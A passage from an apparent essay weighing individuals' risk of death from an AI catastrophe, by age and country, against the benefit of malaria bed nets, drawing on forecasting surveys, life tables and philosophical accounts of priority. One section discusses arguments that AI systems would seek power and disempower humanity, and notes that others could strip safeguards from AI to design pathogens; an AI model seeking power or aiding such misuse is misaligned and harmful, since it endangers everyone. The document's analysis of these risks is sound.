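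## How probable a lethal AI catastrophe is and when it might come

Bostrom and his critics argue about how much risk people should accept. A living person's risk of being killed by AI depends on when dangerous AI is likely to arrive and how likely it is to kill her once it does. Published estimates usually merge these two forecasts into a single figure, such as a 10 per cent risk this century. A 60-year-old can learn very little about her own risk from that figure alone.

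### Ten per cent this century, at the age of sixty

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the most useful recent figures because it breaks the century into shorter periods. The institute regularly polls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). In May and June 2026 it asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. For a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a 1 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100.

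Suppose a woman is 60 in 2026 and would otherwise die at the end of 2050, aged 84. Half of the 10 per cent probability falls after her death. The table compares the panel's forecast with three invented ones that also reach 10 per cent by 2100.

| When the 10 per cent falls | Her risk of death if the catastrophe kills everyone | Her risk if it kills one person in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All within the next 15 years | 10% | 1% |
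| As the panel expects if progress is rapid | 5% | 0.5% |
| Evenly over the years to 2100 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| All after 2050 | 0 | 0 |

Four forecasters could therefore agree on a probability of 10 per cent and disagree about whether she is in any danger. The dates matter much less to a child of five, who would be 79 in 2100. The number of deaths affects the risk to both, because the panel's definition of a catastrophe covers everything from about 800 million deaths to extinction.

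In the rapid scenario, very capable AI exists by 2030, but half of the risk comes after 2050. Many calculations, including the one by AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, assume a catastrophe happens as soon as such AI arrives. If the panel is right about the delay, that assumption overstates the risk to older people.

### Forecasts of the arrival date

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts the same panel made in April and May 2026 of when AGI will arrive. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must be a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

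The median expert on the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it does not, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The chance reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s, when the woman of 60 would be over 90.

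Dangerous AI could come well before this milestone. A system would not count if its developer never sold it, if it were ten times as expensive as human workers, or if it failed at a few occupations. An AI could also help to make a biological weapon without being skilled at every office job. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters, who were asked when AI would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. The median respondent expected this after 2030, but when the researchers then ran the test, existing models already matched the team.

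The LEAP panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, succeeding 80 per cent of the time. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This result is some reason to treat 2050 as late, though success at software doesn't show that AI will soon master every occupation.

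Other groups expect AGI much sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) reports a survey of US national security professionals, nearly half of whom had worked at the Defense Department. Their best guess for AGI was 2032. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential security. The median respondent gave AGI an even chance of existing by 2033. A commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, so the date probably reflects who attended as well as what they know.

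"AGI" also has more than one meaning. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses it for AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Such AI might arrive long before AI that can do every office job.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid progress, predicts when a narrower milestone, which it calls the Automated Coder, will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier. The Automated Coder could not itself kill anyone, but it might speed up AI research and so bring forward a system that could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that AI can assist research, and better AI can assist it more,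 without the process becoming able to run by itself. Anyone who uses the Automated Coder's date to estimate when a lethal system will arrive therefore has to add a guess about how long the remaining steps will take.

### Estimates of extinction and mass death

For several years, the most familiar figure was the 5 per cent from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey asked how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent running from 0 to 70 per cent. The question set no deadline, so the survey doesn't show how much of the 5 per cent falls within a particular lifetime.

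Another question in that survey was closer to what a complaint requires, because it assumed that AI had come to outperform humans at all tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, in that case, 38 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at least a 10 per cent chance.

The 2026 estimates are no closer together. The 59 safety leaders gave a median of 25 per cent, and a mean of 34, for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a version of the 2023 question was about 50 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between this and the researchers' 5 per cent partly to the kind of people who choose to attend such an event. Both 2026 figures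 are better evidence of what worried people believe than of what experts in general believe.

LEAP chooses its members more broadly, but its 10 per cent applies only if progress is rapid. If progress is slow, and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert's estimates fall to 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives some indication of how likely rapid progress is. The average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to judge in 2030 that the rapid scenario had best matched events. The institute revised its wording after readers objected that a forecast of other people's votes is not a probability. Treating the 23 per cent as a probability anyway, and assuming slow progress otherwise, gives a chance of about 3.8 per cent of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Giving some weight to scenarios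 in between would raise that figure.

One person's chance of death also depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. In the institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts' median estimates were 12 per cent for an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 3 per cent for extinction. That suggests about a quarter of such catastrophes would kill nearly everyone. If the rest killed one person in five, the average catastrophe would kill 40 per cent of people, and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would mean a 4 per cent chance of death for someone who lived through the whole period.

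Other recent surveys use much lower thresholds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), they judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. But an event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Even a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths would expose the average person to a risk of only about 1 in 80,000. Among the national security professionals, 40 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe killing ten million people or more, which implies a risk of at least 1 in 16,000 for the average person. These events would be terrible, but at their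 minimum size they would give no individual a strong ex ante complaint.

A few researchers have asked AI systems instead. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, a far narrower spread than among the surveyed researchers. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

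*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Responsible AI UK's account of a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, reports that most did not name existential threats when asked what worried them most about AI. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5 per cent, because someone can think extinction possible and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

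### Death and loss of control

Many of the highest estimates include futures in which AI takes power but most people survive. Such a future might be dreadful and give people serious complaints, but a complaint about being killed must rest on a forecast of deaths. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." Despite the headline, Christiano does not give a probability of extinction in this quotation. Similarly, 33 per cent of the national security professionals expected an irreversible loss of control within ten years, but this does not mean they expected to be killed.

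Leaving out these futures does not always lower the estimate, because a catastrophe can also kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports forecasts by 22 people who disagreed about AI. The median member of the concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The sceptics' median was 0.12 per cent. When asked whether more than 60 per cent of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100, the groups gave medians of 32 per cent and 1 per cent. This second question covered deaths from any cause, so the rise does not come only from AI. Still, someone can be very sceptical about extinction and much less sceptical about her own chance of a violent death.

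Misuse is the most likely way for AI to cause mass death without anyone losing control of it. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger from superintelligence is the power it would give people, including those who want to kill as many others as possible. He imagines a cultist asking an AI to design a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and causes no symptoms at first. Even if well-behaved systems refuse, that may not help, because other people can remove the safeguards or build systems without them. Some people do want to kill on a large scale. In the 1990s, by one historian's account, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people.

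### Why the sceptics' numbers are low

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that societies adapt. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences and use the police, and they would have advanced AI to help them. Aum's attacks killed dozens of people, not millions. The biosecurity experts' estimates partly supported this reply. They put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. Given certain AI abilities, the estimate rose to 1.5 per cent, but it fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also adopted safeguards and genetic screening became mandatory. Some LEAP panellists also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

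Nielsen answers that institutions may not have time to adapt. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The sceptics' reply is therefore strongest if AI arrives slowly. This may be why the panel's estimate for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress.

Other sceptics doubt that AI systems would try to take power at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the argument behind Carlsmith's estimate. Its central idea is that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that this is enough to determine what an agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also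 cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would permanently disempower humanity to achieve their goals.

One common defence is that developers will fail to give AI exactly the goals they want. Thorstad agrees that small failures are likely, but says an AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would endanger nobody. He finds that the known examples of larger failures come mostly from simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused on moral grounds.

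This last piece of evidence is weak because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not predict what it does during a long task with real tools, and an agent can understand a moral reason without acting on it. Thorstad's distinction between what would be useful to an agent and what the agent will do also applies here.

Thorstad's objections to the mathematical arguments are stronger. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns an agent moving between states that carry different rewards. Most ways of arranging those rewards among the states favour moves that keep more options open. Shutdown leaves only one option, so most arrangements favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so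 by the same reasoning most agents would go there. Either designers have an easy way to make AI harmless, or counting options is a poor guide to what intelligent agents do.

He also doubts that counting the possible reward arrangements shows which ones an agent is likely to have. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the road than to help her, but that does not make a decently raised person likely to harm her. An AI's likely behavior depends on how training shapes its goals, which the theorem does not cover.

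Thorstad gives no probability, and a failed argument for danger is not evidence of safety. Carlsmith's figures suggest how much Thorstad's objections could change an estimate. The objections bear on two of Carlsmith's steps: that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (40 per cent), and that some dangerous systems would then seek power in harmful ways (65 per cent). If Thorstad persuaded someone to lower both to 10 per cent, the 7.9 per cent risk would fall to 0.3 per cent. That person could still fear misuse, which Thorstad's paper does not address.

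### Twelve scenarios

No survey settles which of these views is right. Named individuals disagree even more widely, from Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 per cent to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). It is therefore more useful to see how the ranking of AI safety and aid changes across a few fixed probabilities. Each probability below is the chance that a person alive when AI arrives is killed by it, allowing for the possibility that a catastrophe leaves survivors.

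| Chance of death, given arrival | Who holds a view near it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, on extinction or permanent collapse |
| 1% | The median LEAP expert, if progress is rapid and a catastrophe would kill one person in ten |
| 5% | The median LEAP expert, if progress is rapid and a catastrophe would kill about half of humanity; the median AI researcher in 2023, if every bad outcome meant death |
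| 25% | The median AI safety leader at the 2026 summit, if every bad outcome meant death; the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration |

The matches are approximate because most of these people forecast the risk by 2100, not the risk if AI arrives. For someone who thinks AI is 80 per cent likely to arrive this century, a 25 per cent risk by 2100 implies a risk of about 31 per cent if it does.

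| Arrival | Who holds a view near it |
|---|---|
| In 5 years (2031) | The national security professionals (2032) and the AI safety leaders (2033) |
| In 15 years (2041) | Cotra in 2022 (a median of about 2040); the early end of the LEAP experts' range (a 25 per cent chance by 2039, if AGI comes this century) |
| In 40 years (2066) | The late end of the LEAP experts' range (a 75 per cent chance by 2065, on the same condition) |

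The LEAP median of 2050 falls between the last two dates. Combining the four chances with the three dates gives twelve scenarios, each of which assumes that any catastrophe happens in the year AI arrives. Some scenarios have more support than others, because the safety leaders expect AI soon and think it very dangerous, while LEAP's typical expert expects it later and thinks it less dangerous. Few people in these surveys combine a 25 per cent chance of death with a wait of forty years, although someone could reasonably do so if they thought safety research would achieve little even with that much time.

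## How age and arrival date change what a person stands to lose

To turn one of the twelve scenarios into a particular person's complaint, we also need her age.

### From a forecast to one person's loss

A person's exposure is a sum with one term for each possible arrival date:

Exposure = Σ pₜ × kₜ × sₜ

Here pₜ is the chance that dangerous AI arrives t years from now, kₜ is the chance that it kills a person alive at that time, and sₜ is the chance that this particular person lives that long.

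Exposure counts every death equally. Expected years lost also counts the life that would have followed:

Years lost = Σ pₜ × kₜ × sₜ × eₜ

The new term, eₜ, is the average number of further years for someone who has reached her age at that date.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in 2031, in 2041, in 2066 or never, and that it would kill 5 per cent of the people alive at the time. On current death rates, a British child of five then has a 3.7 per cent chance of being killed by AI and an expected loss of 2.1 years of life. A person of 30 has almost the same chance of being killed, 3.5 per cent, but an expected loss of 1.2 years. For a person of 75, the figures are 1.5 per cent and about six weeks. The child's chance of being killed is less than two and a half times that of the person of 75, but the child's expected loss is about eighteen times as large.

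Multiplying sₜ by eₜ gives the part of a person's remaining life expectancy that comes after the arrival date. A British person of 30 can expect 52.4 more years. If AI arrives in fifteen years, about 14.9 of those years come before it, and only the 37.6 that come after are at stake. Each further year of delay reduces the years at stake by a fraction of a year equal to her chance of being alive in that year, which is almost a full year for young people and much less for a person of 90.

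### A British life and a Malian life

The next table uses death rates from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which the statistics website GeoRank republishes as life tables for 2026. The United Kingdom represents rich countries and Mali represents poor ones. The table shows the years lost if AI kills everyone on arrival, so the reader can multiply them by any chance of death to get the expected loss.

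| Age in 2026 | Arrival | UK: chance of being alive | UK: years lost | Mali: chance of being alive | Mali: years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2031 | 100% | 72.1 | 99% | 57.0 |
| 5 | 2041 | 100% | 62.1 | 97% | 47.2 |
| 5 | 2066 | 98% | 37.3 | 87% | 24.0 |
| 30 | 2031 | 100% | 47.5 | 98% | 35.3 |
| 30 | 2041 | 99% | 37.6 | 93% | 25.7 |
| 30 | 2066 | 86% | 14.0 | 59% | 5.5 |
| 75 | 2031 | 85% | 7.9 | 58% | 2.8 |
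| 75 | 2041 | 37% | 1.6 | 5% | 0.1 |
| 75 | 2066 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If the chance of being killed is 5 per cent, the British child, who stands to lose 72.1 years, has an expected loss of 3.6 years. The 75-year-old, who stands to lose 7.9 years, has an expected loss of less than five months. The child's expected loss is 26 days at 0.1 per cent, the sceptics' level, and 18 years at 25 per cent.

A later arrival date reduces the loss at every age. Moving it from 2031 to 2066 roughly halves the British child's loss, cuts the 30-year-old's by 70 per cent and eliminates the 75-year-old's. The child's loss falls by the smallest proportion but by the most years, because she is almost sure to live through all 35 extra years before AI arrives. On these assumptions, delay is good for her even if it makes AI no safer.

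The figures for old people hide a large difference between the sexes. According to the *Abridged Life Tables for Japan 2024* from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, a woman of 75 has a 57 per cent chance of reaching 90 and could then expect 5.6 more years. A man of the same age has a 34 per cent chance and could then expect 4.3. An arrival fifteen years away therefore puts an average of 3.2 years of her life at stake and 1.5 of his.

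The table also understates what young people stand to lose, because it assumes that death rates never improve. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives the example of Chloe, who was born in 2000. At 2026 death rates she can expect to live another 58.0 years, but with the improvements the ONS expects, she can expect another 62.6. Nearly all the extra 4.6 years come late in her life, so they increase her loss by a larger proportion the later AI arrives, from about a tenth if it arrives in 2041 to nearly a quarter if it arrives in 2066.

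Whether AI arrives early or late, a Malian stands to lose fewer years than a British person of the same age. If it arrives in 2066, a Malian who is 30 today stands to lose 5.5 years and a British person 14.0. If years lost determine the strength of a complaint, poverty weakens the Malian's complaint about AI by shortening her life in other ways. Many people would find that unfair. Statisticians who measure the global burden of disease avoid part of the problem by using one reference life table for all countries, so a death at 70 counts as the same number of years lost everywhere. If the Malian were assigned the same remaining years at 70 as a British person, her loss would rise to 9.7 years. It would still be smaller than the British person's because she is less likely to reach 70.

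Comparing whole countries gives a different picture, because Mali's population is so young. The median Malian is about 16 and can expect to live about 52 more years, whereas the median British person is about 40 and can expect about 43. On these figures, the typical Malian would lose about 47 years in an AI catastrophe in 2031, and the typical British person about 38. Bostrom writes that poor countries' younger populations narrow the gap in average remaining life with rich countries but do not close it. Comparing medians is cruder than averaging over the whole population, but it suggests that the gap reverses for these two countries.

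### Everyone now alive

Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* reports that the United Nations projects a world population of 8.30 billion for July 2026, with a median age of 31.1. Of these people, 47 per cent are under 30 and about 4 per cent are 75 or older. Applying GeoRank's world life table to each five-year age group gives a rough estimate of how many of them would be alive at each arrival date, and how many years they would lose if AI then killed everybody.

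| | Arrival in 2031 | Arrival in 2041 | Arrival in 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people now alive who would still be alive | 96% | 87% | 57% |
| The same share among people now under 30 | 99% | 98% | 89% |
| The same share among people now 30 or older | 93% | 77% | 29% |
| Average years lost per person now alive | 40 | 31 | 13 |
| Share of all years lost that falls on people now under 30 | 67% | 72% | 89% |

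People under 30 are just under half of the population, but they bear two-thirds of the loss from an early catastrophe and nearly nine-tenths from a late one. People now 75 or older bear less than 0.5 per cent of the loss even if AI arrives in 2031.

The average person now alive can expect to live about 45 more years, more than the 40 in Bostrom's model, partly because people who have survived childhood can expect to reach an older age than newborns.

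These estimates use the same death rates for everyone in an age group. Young people are concentrated in countries with higher death rates, so the table slightly understates their risk of dying from ordinary causes. Assuming no medical progress has the opposite effect. The table also leaves out everyone born after 2026, although a catastrophe in 2066 would kill billions of them too.

### Is a death at two worse than a death at twenty?

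If we count years lost, a toddler's death is worse than a young adult's. If both died today, a British two-year-old would lose 80 years and a 20-year-old 62. If AI arrives in 2041, they would be 17 and 35 and stand to lose 65 and 47 years, so the complaint of today's 20-year-old is about 73 per cent as strong as the toddler's. If it arrives in 2066, the complaint is 57 per cent as strong.

Newborns in Mali are an exception to the rule. They stand to lose 61.1 expected years, fewer than the 63.9 that one-year-olds do, because nearly 6 per cent of babies there die in their first year.

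Many people think that a young adult's death is worse than a baby's, and the philosopher Jeff McMahan has an explanation that does not depend on infant mortality. On his account of time-relative interests, how much someone's future matters to her now depends on how good it would be and on how closely her mind is connected to the person who would live it. Memories, plans and settled desires link a 20-year-old to herself at 40. A baby has very few such links, so although she loses a great deal by dying, her interest in that future is weak.

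A toddler falls somewhere between the two. If a toddler and a 20-year-old both die today, the 20-year-old has the stronger complaint if the toddler's connection to her future is less than about 78 per cent as strong as the 20-year-old's. McMahan gives no such percentage, and nobody has a good way to measure one.

McMahan's time-relative interest account becomes harder to apply when the death is years away. A two-year-old whom AI would kill in 2041 would die at 17, with plans and friendships of her own. Her interest in avoiding that death is weak if we judge it by her mind today, but nearly as strong as an adult's if we judge it by her mind at the time of death, in which case her extra years again give her the stronger complaint. McMahan's view of injuries before birth supports using her mind at the time of death. He argues that injuring a fetus can be worse than killing it, because the injured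 fetus grows into a person with strong interests that the injury harms. By that reasoning, his account weakens a toddler's complaint about dying of malaria this year but hardly weakens her complaint about being killed by AI at 17.

The fair-innings view holds that someone who dies before reaching a normal span of life, often about seventy years, has missed her fair share. Bostrom cites Harris and Williams for this view in bioethics. In its simplest form, everyone below that age has an equal claim to reach it, so the toddler and the 20-year-old have equal complaints and a person of 75 has little or none. A version that gives more weight to people who fall further short favours the toddler. If AI killed both in 2041, the toddler would die 53 years short of seventy and the 20-year-old 35 years short.

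### Bostrom's four accounts of who is worse off

Years lost measure how much a person would gain by being saved. Prioritarians think that a gain of the same size should count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom compares these two considerations to reasons for giving a hundred dollars to a poor person rather than a rich one. The poor person may benefit more from the money, and may also have a stronger claim to an equal benefit because their life is going worse.

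He considers four ways in which length of life could affect how well off someone is:

1. Remaining life years: people with fewer years ahead of them are worse off.
2. Life years already had: people who have lived for fewer years are worse off.
3. Total life years: people whose whole lives will be shorter are worse off.
4. Full cup: dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living much longer than that adds little.

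Bostrom rejects the second account with an example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who have a genetic condition that will kill both at 30. There is only one dose of a therapy that would let its recipient live to 50. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because he has lived less. Their claims seem equal, as the third account implies, or the 20-year-old's seems stronger, as the first implies.

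This disease kills people at the same age, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill them in the same year, and so at different ages. In Bostrom's example both patients would die at 30, so it doesn't show that someone who dies at 17 is no worse off than someone who dies at 35. Whether a 20-year-old gets more or less priority than a toddler therefore depends on whether we compare their ordinary prospects or the lives they would have if AI killed them.

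| Account | 20-year-old's priority, judged by ordinary prospects | 20-year-old's priority, if AI kills both in 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life years | Higher: 62 years left against the toddler's 80 | Equal: each has 15 years left |
| Life years already had | Lower: 20 years against 2 | Lower: 35 years against 17 |
| Total life years | About equal in the UK, slightly lower in Mali | Lower: 35 years against 17 |
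| Full cup | About equal in the UK, slightly lower in Mali | Lower: 35 years short of seventy against 53 |

The ex ante rule favours the column for ordinary prospects, because someone with a small risk of being killed by AI will probably live out an ordinary life. The ex post rule favours the other column, because it is based on the people the catastrophe would actually kill. Only the first of the four accounts ever gives the 20-year-old higher priority than the toddler.

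How much this priority strengthens the complaint depends on its weight. If the weight were inversely proportional to the years a person has left, the 20-year-old's greater priority would cancel the toddler's greater loss. The same would hold for a 75-year-old, so all deaths today would count equally. A milder weight would only narrow the gap.

The full-cup account also changes how much people can lose. If years after seventy are worth little, a person of 75 has almost nothing at stake in an AI catastrophe, and a person of 30 has almost nothing at stake in one that comes in 2066. If AI arrives in 2066, the 20-year-old will be 60, with about ten years left before seventy, while the toddler will be 42, with 28 years left. Her complaint then falls from 57 per cent of the toddler's to roughly 36 per cent.

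Bostrom rejects this account because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. A year later, the survivors would give up even less. The study also counts against a simple adjustment for health. According to GeoRank, the average person who reaches 60 can expect about 14 healthy years out of nearly 22, so counting only healthy years would remove about a third of their loss. But most of the patients valued a year in poor health at eleven-twelfths or more of a healthy one.

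### If survivors live for centuries

All the figures so far are based on ordinary lifespans for people who survive AI's arrival. In arguing for an early launch, Bostrom assumes that survivors would live about 1,400 more years on average. If he is right, a person who dies in an AI catastrophe loses those years too. The next table shows 1,400 multiplied by the chance that a person lives until the arrival date, rounded to the nearest ten.

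| Age in 2026 | UK, 2031 | UK, 2041 | UK, 2066 | Mali, 2031 | Mali, 2041 | Mali, 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,370 | 1,380 | 1,360 | 1,220 |
| 30 | 1,400 | 1,380 | 1,200 | 1,370 | 1,310 | 830 |
| 75 | 1,190 | 520 | 0 | 820 | 80 | 0 |

The loss is now very large for anyone who could live to see AI arrive. On ordinary lifespans, the British child's loss from an arrival in 2031 was nine times the 75-year-old's. Here it is only 1.2 times as large, because everybody who reaches the arrival date has the same life ahead. The remaining difference comes from the older person's lower chance of living that long, and it grows the later AI arrives. For an arrival in 2041 the child's loss is 2.7 times as large, and by 2066 the older person has nothing at stake.

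If AI arrives earlier, the world's losses are less concentrated on the young. People now under 30 bear about 49 per cent of the total loss if it arrives in 2031, which is close to their share of the population, and 73 per cent if it arrives in 2066. With the earlier date, a 20-year-old's complaint is also practically equal to a toddler's on the years-lost view, because each stands to lose about 1,400 years.

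Discounting later years shrinks these numbers without changing the ratios. At Bostrom's rate of 3 per cent a year, the British child would stand to lose about 33 years from an arrival in 2031, and the person of 75 about 28 years.

A delay between AI's arrival and a cure for ageing matters more, and mainly to the old. If the cure took five years, the British 75-year-old would have to live to 85 to benefit from an arrival in 2031, which lowers the chance of reaching the cure from 85 per cent to 64 per cent. For an arrival in 2041, the chance falls from 37 per cent to 14 per cent. The 30-year-old's chance hardly changes for either date.

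In this variant, a later date no longer helps the people whose losses it reduces. On ordinary lifespans, a person of 75 has less to lose in 2041 than in 2031 because they have lived the years in between. Here their loss falls from 1,190 years to 520 mainly because they will probably have died without reaching the long life, so the smaller loss reflects worse prospects.

The prospect of such a long life also changes which accounts give old people a complaint. The full-cup account looks least plausible here, because it implies that 1,400 extra years would add little for someone who has already reached 75. The fair-innings view could adapt, because what counts as a fair innings depends on how long people normally live. Bostrom observes that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably lengthen to match, and someone who died at 80 would have missed most of it. He adds that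 on the total-life account, if radical life extension were coming even without AI, people who would die before it came would count as much worse off than everyone else, and so would have greater priority.

Children at risk of malaria would also stand to lose the long life that AI might bring. Suppose that AI arrives in 2041 with a 5 per cent chance of killing each person alive, and gives survivors another 1,400 years. A Malian two-year-old would then lose about 1,290 years on average by dying of malaria today, compared with about 61 if survivors lived ordinary lives. Her expected loss from AI would rise from about 2.5 years to 67. The long life multiplies her loss from malaria by about 21 and her loss from AI by about 27, so her complaint about AI becomes only about a third stronger relative to her complaint about malaria.

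## The point at which AI safety overtakes global health aid

A Malian two-year-old would lose about 63 years of life if malaria killed her today and about 50 if AI killed her in 2041. To compare her two complaints, a donor also needs to know how much a donation would reduce each risk. Researchers have measured the effect of bed nets fairly well.

### What a net does for one child

The best recent figures come from GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026). GiveWell is an American organisation that estimates how much good charities do per dollar. This $276 million grant, its largest ever, will buy 92 million insecticide-treated nets (ITNs) for the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Other funders would have supplied some nets anyway, so GiveWell credits the grant with 46 million additional ones, at about $6 each, and expects it to prevent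 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death. Most places have less malaria than the DRC, and GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives a higher average of $5,500 per life saved for the net grants of 2022 to 2024.

Dividing 67,000 deaths by 46 million nets gives about 0.15 per cent, or one death prevented for every 690 nets. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' essay, one participant used 0.3 per cent, and another calculated that 330 million nets would then almost certainly save nearly a million people. A participant explained that 0.3 per cent applied only to some unusually vulnerable people and that the average was much lower, since otherwise a billion dollars would save about a million lives, far more than GiveWell estimates.

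The 0.3 per cent figure is about twice as high as it should be as an average for all nets, but too low for a child who sleeps under one. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) explains the difference. Households use only about 63 per cent of the nets they receive, each net in use covers 1.8 people, and about one in six of those people is under five. It therefore takes about five nets to protect one more small child, and small children get most of the benefit.

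GiveWell calculates the benefit to a child by multiplying her yearly risk of dying from malaria without a net, the fraction of that risk a net removes, and the number of years a net lasts. The table makes this calculation for Uganda, for the campaign in GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — ITN Campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, 2025*, and for a 2026 campaign in Ituri, a Congolese province with very high malaria mortality. GiveWell also helped fund the Ituri campaign (GiveWell 2026).

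| Place | Yearly risk of death from malaria, under five | Fraction a net removes | Years of protection | Fall in one child's risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 0.64% | 51% | 2 | 0.65% |
| Ondo, Nigeria | 0.67% | 54% | 1.8 | 0.65% |
| Ituri, DRC | 1.1% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.83% |

For the DRC as a whole, multiplying a yearly risk of 0.88 per cent by 18 months of protection and Ituri's figure of 50 per cent gives 0.66 per cent. A reasonable benchmark for a child who gets a net is therefore 0.65 per cent, or about 1 in 150. The commenters' 0.3 per cent is close to the benefit of one year's protection. *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading—Part 3*, a critical review, uses GiveWell's 2021 model to derive 2.72 lives saved per 1,000 young children protected for a year, or about 0.27 per cent.

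The benchmark could be wrong by a factor of two or so. In Ituri, GiveWell's middle range for the yearly malaria risk runs from 0.44 to 1.8 per cent. GiveWell also checked its model against a Congolese household survey by comparing children born just before and just after net campaigns. According to its *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, children born in the year after a campaign had a death rate 1.3 percentage points lower, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3.

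### A patient who will almost certainly die

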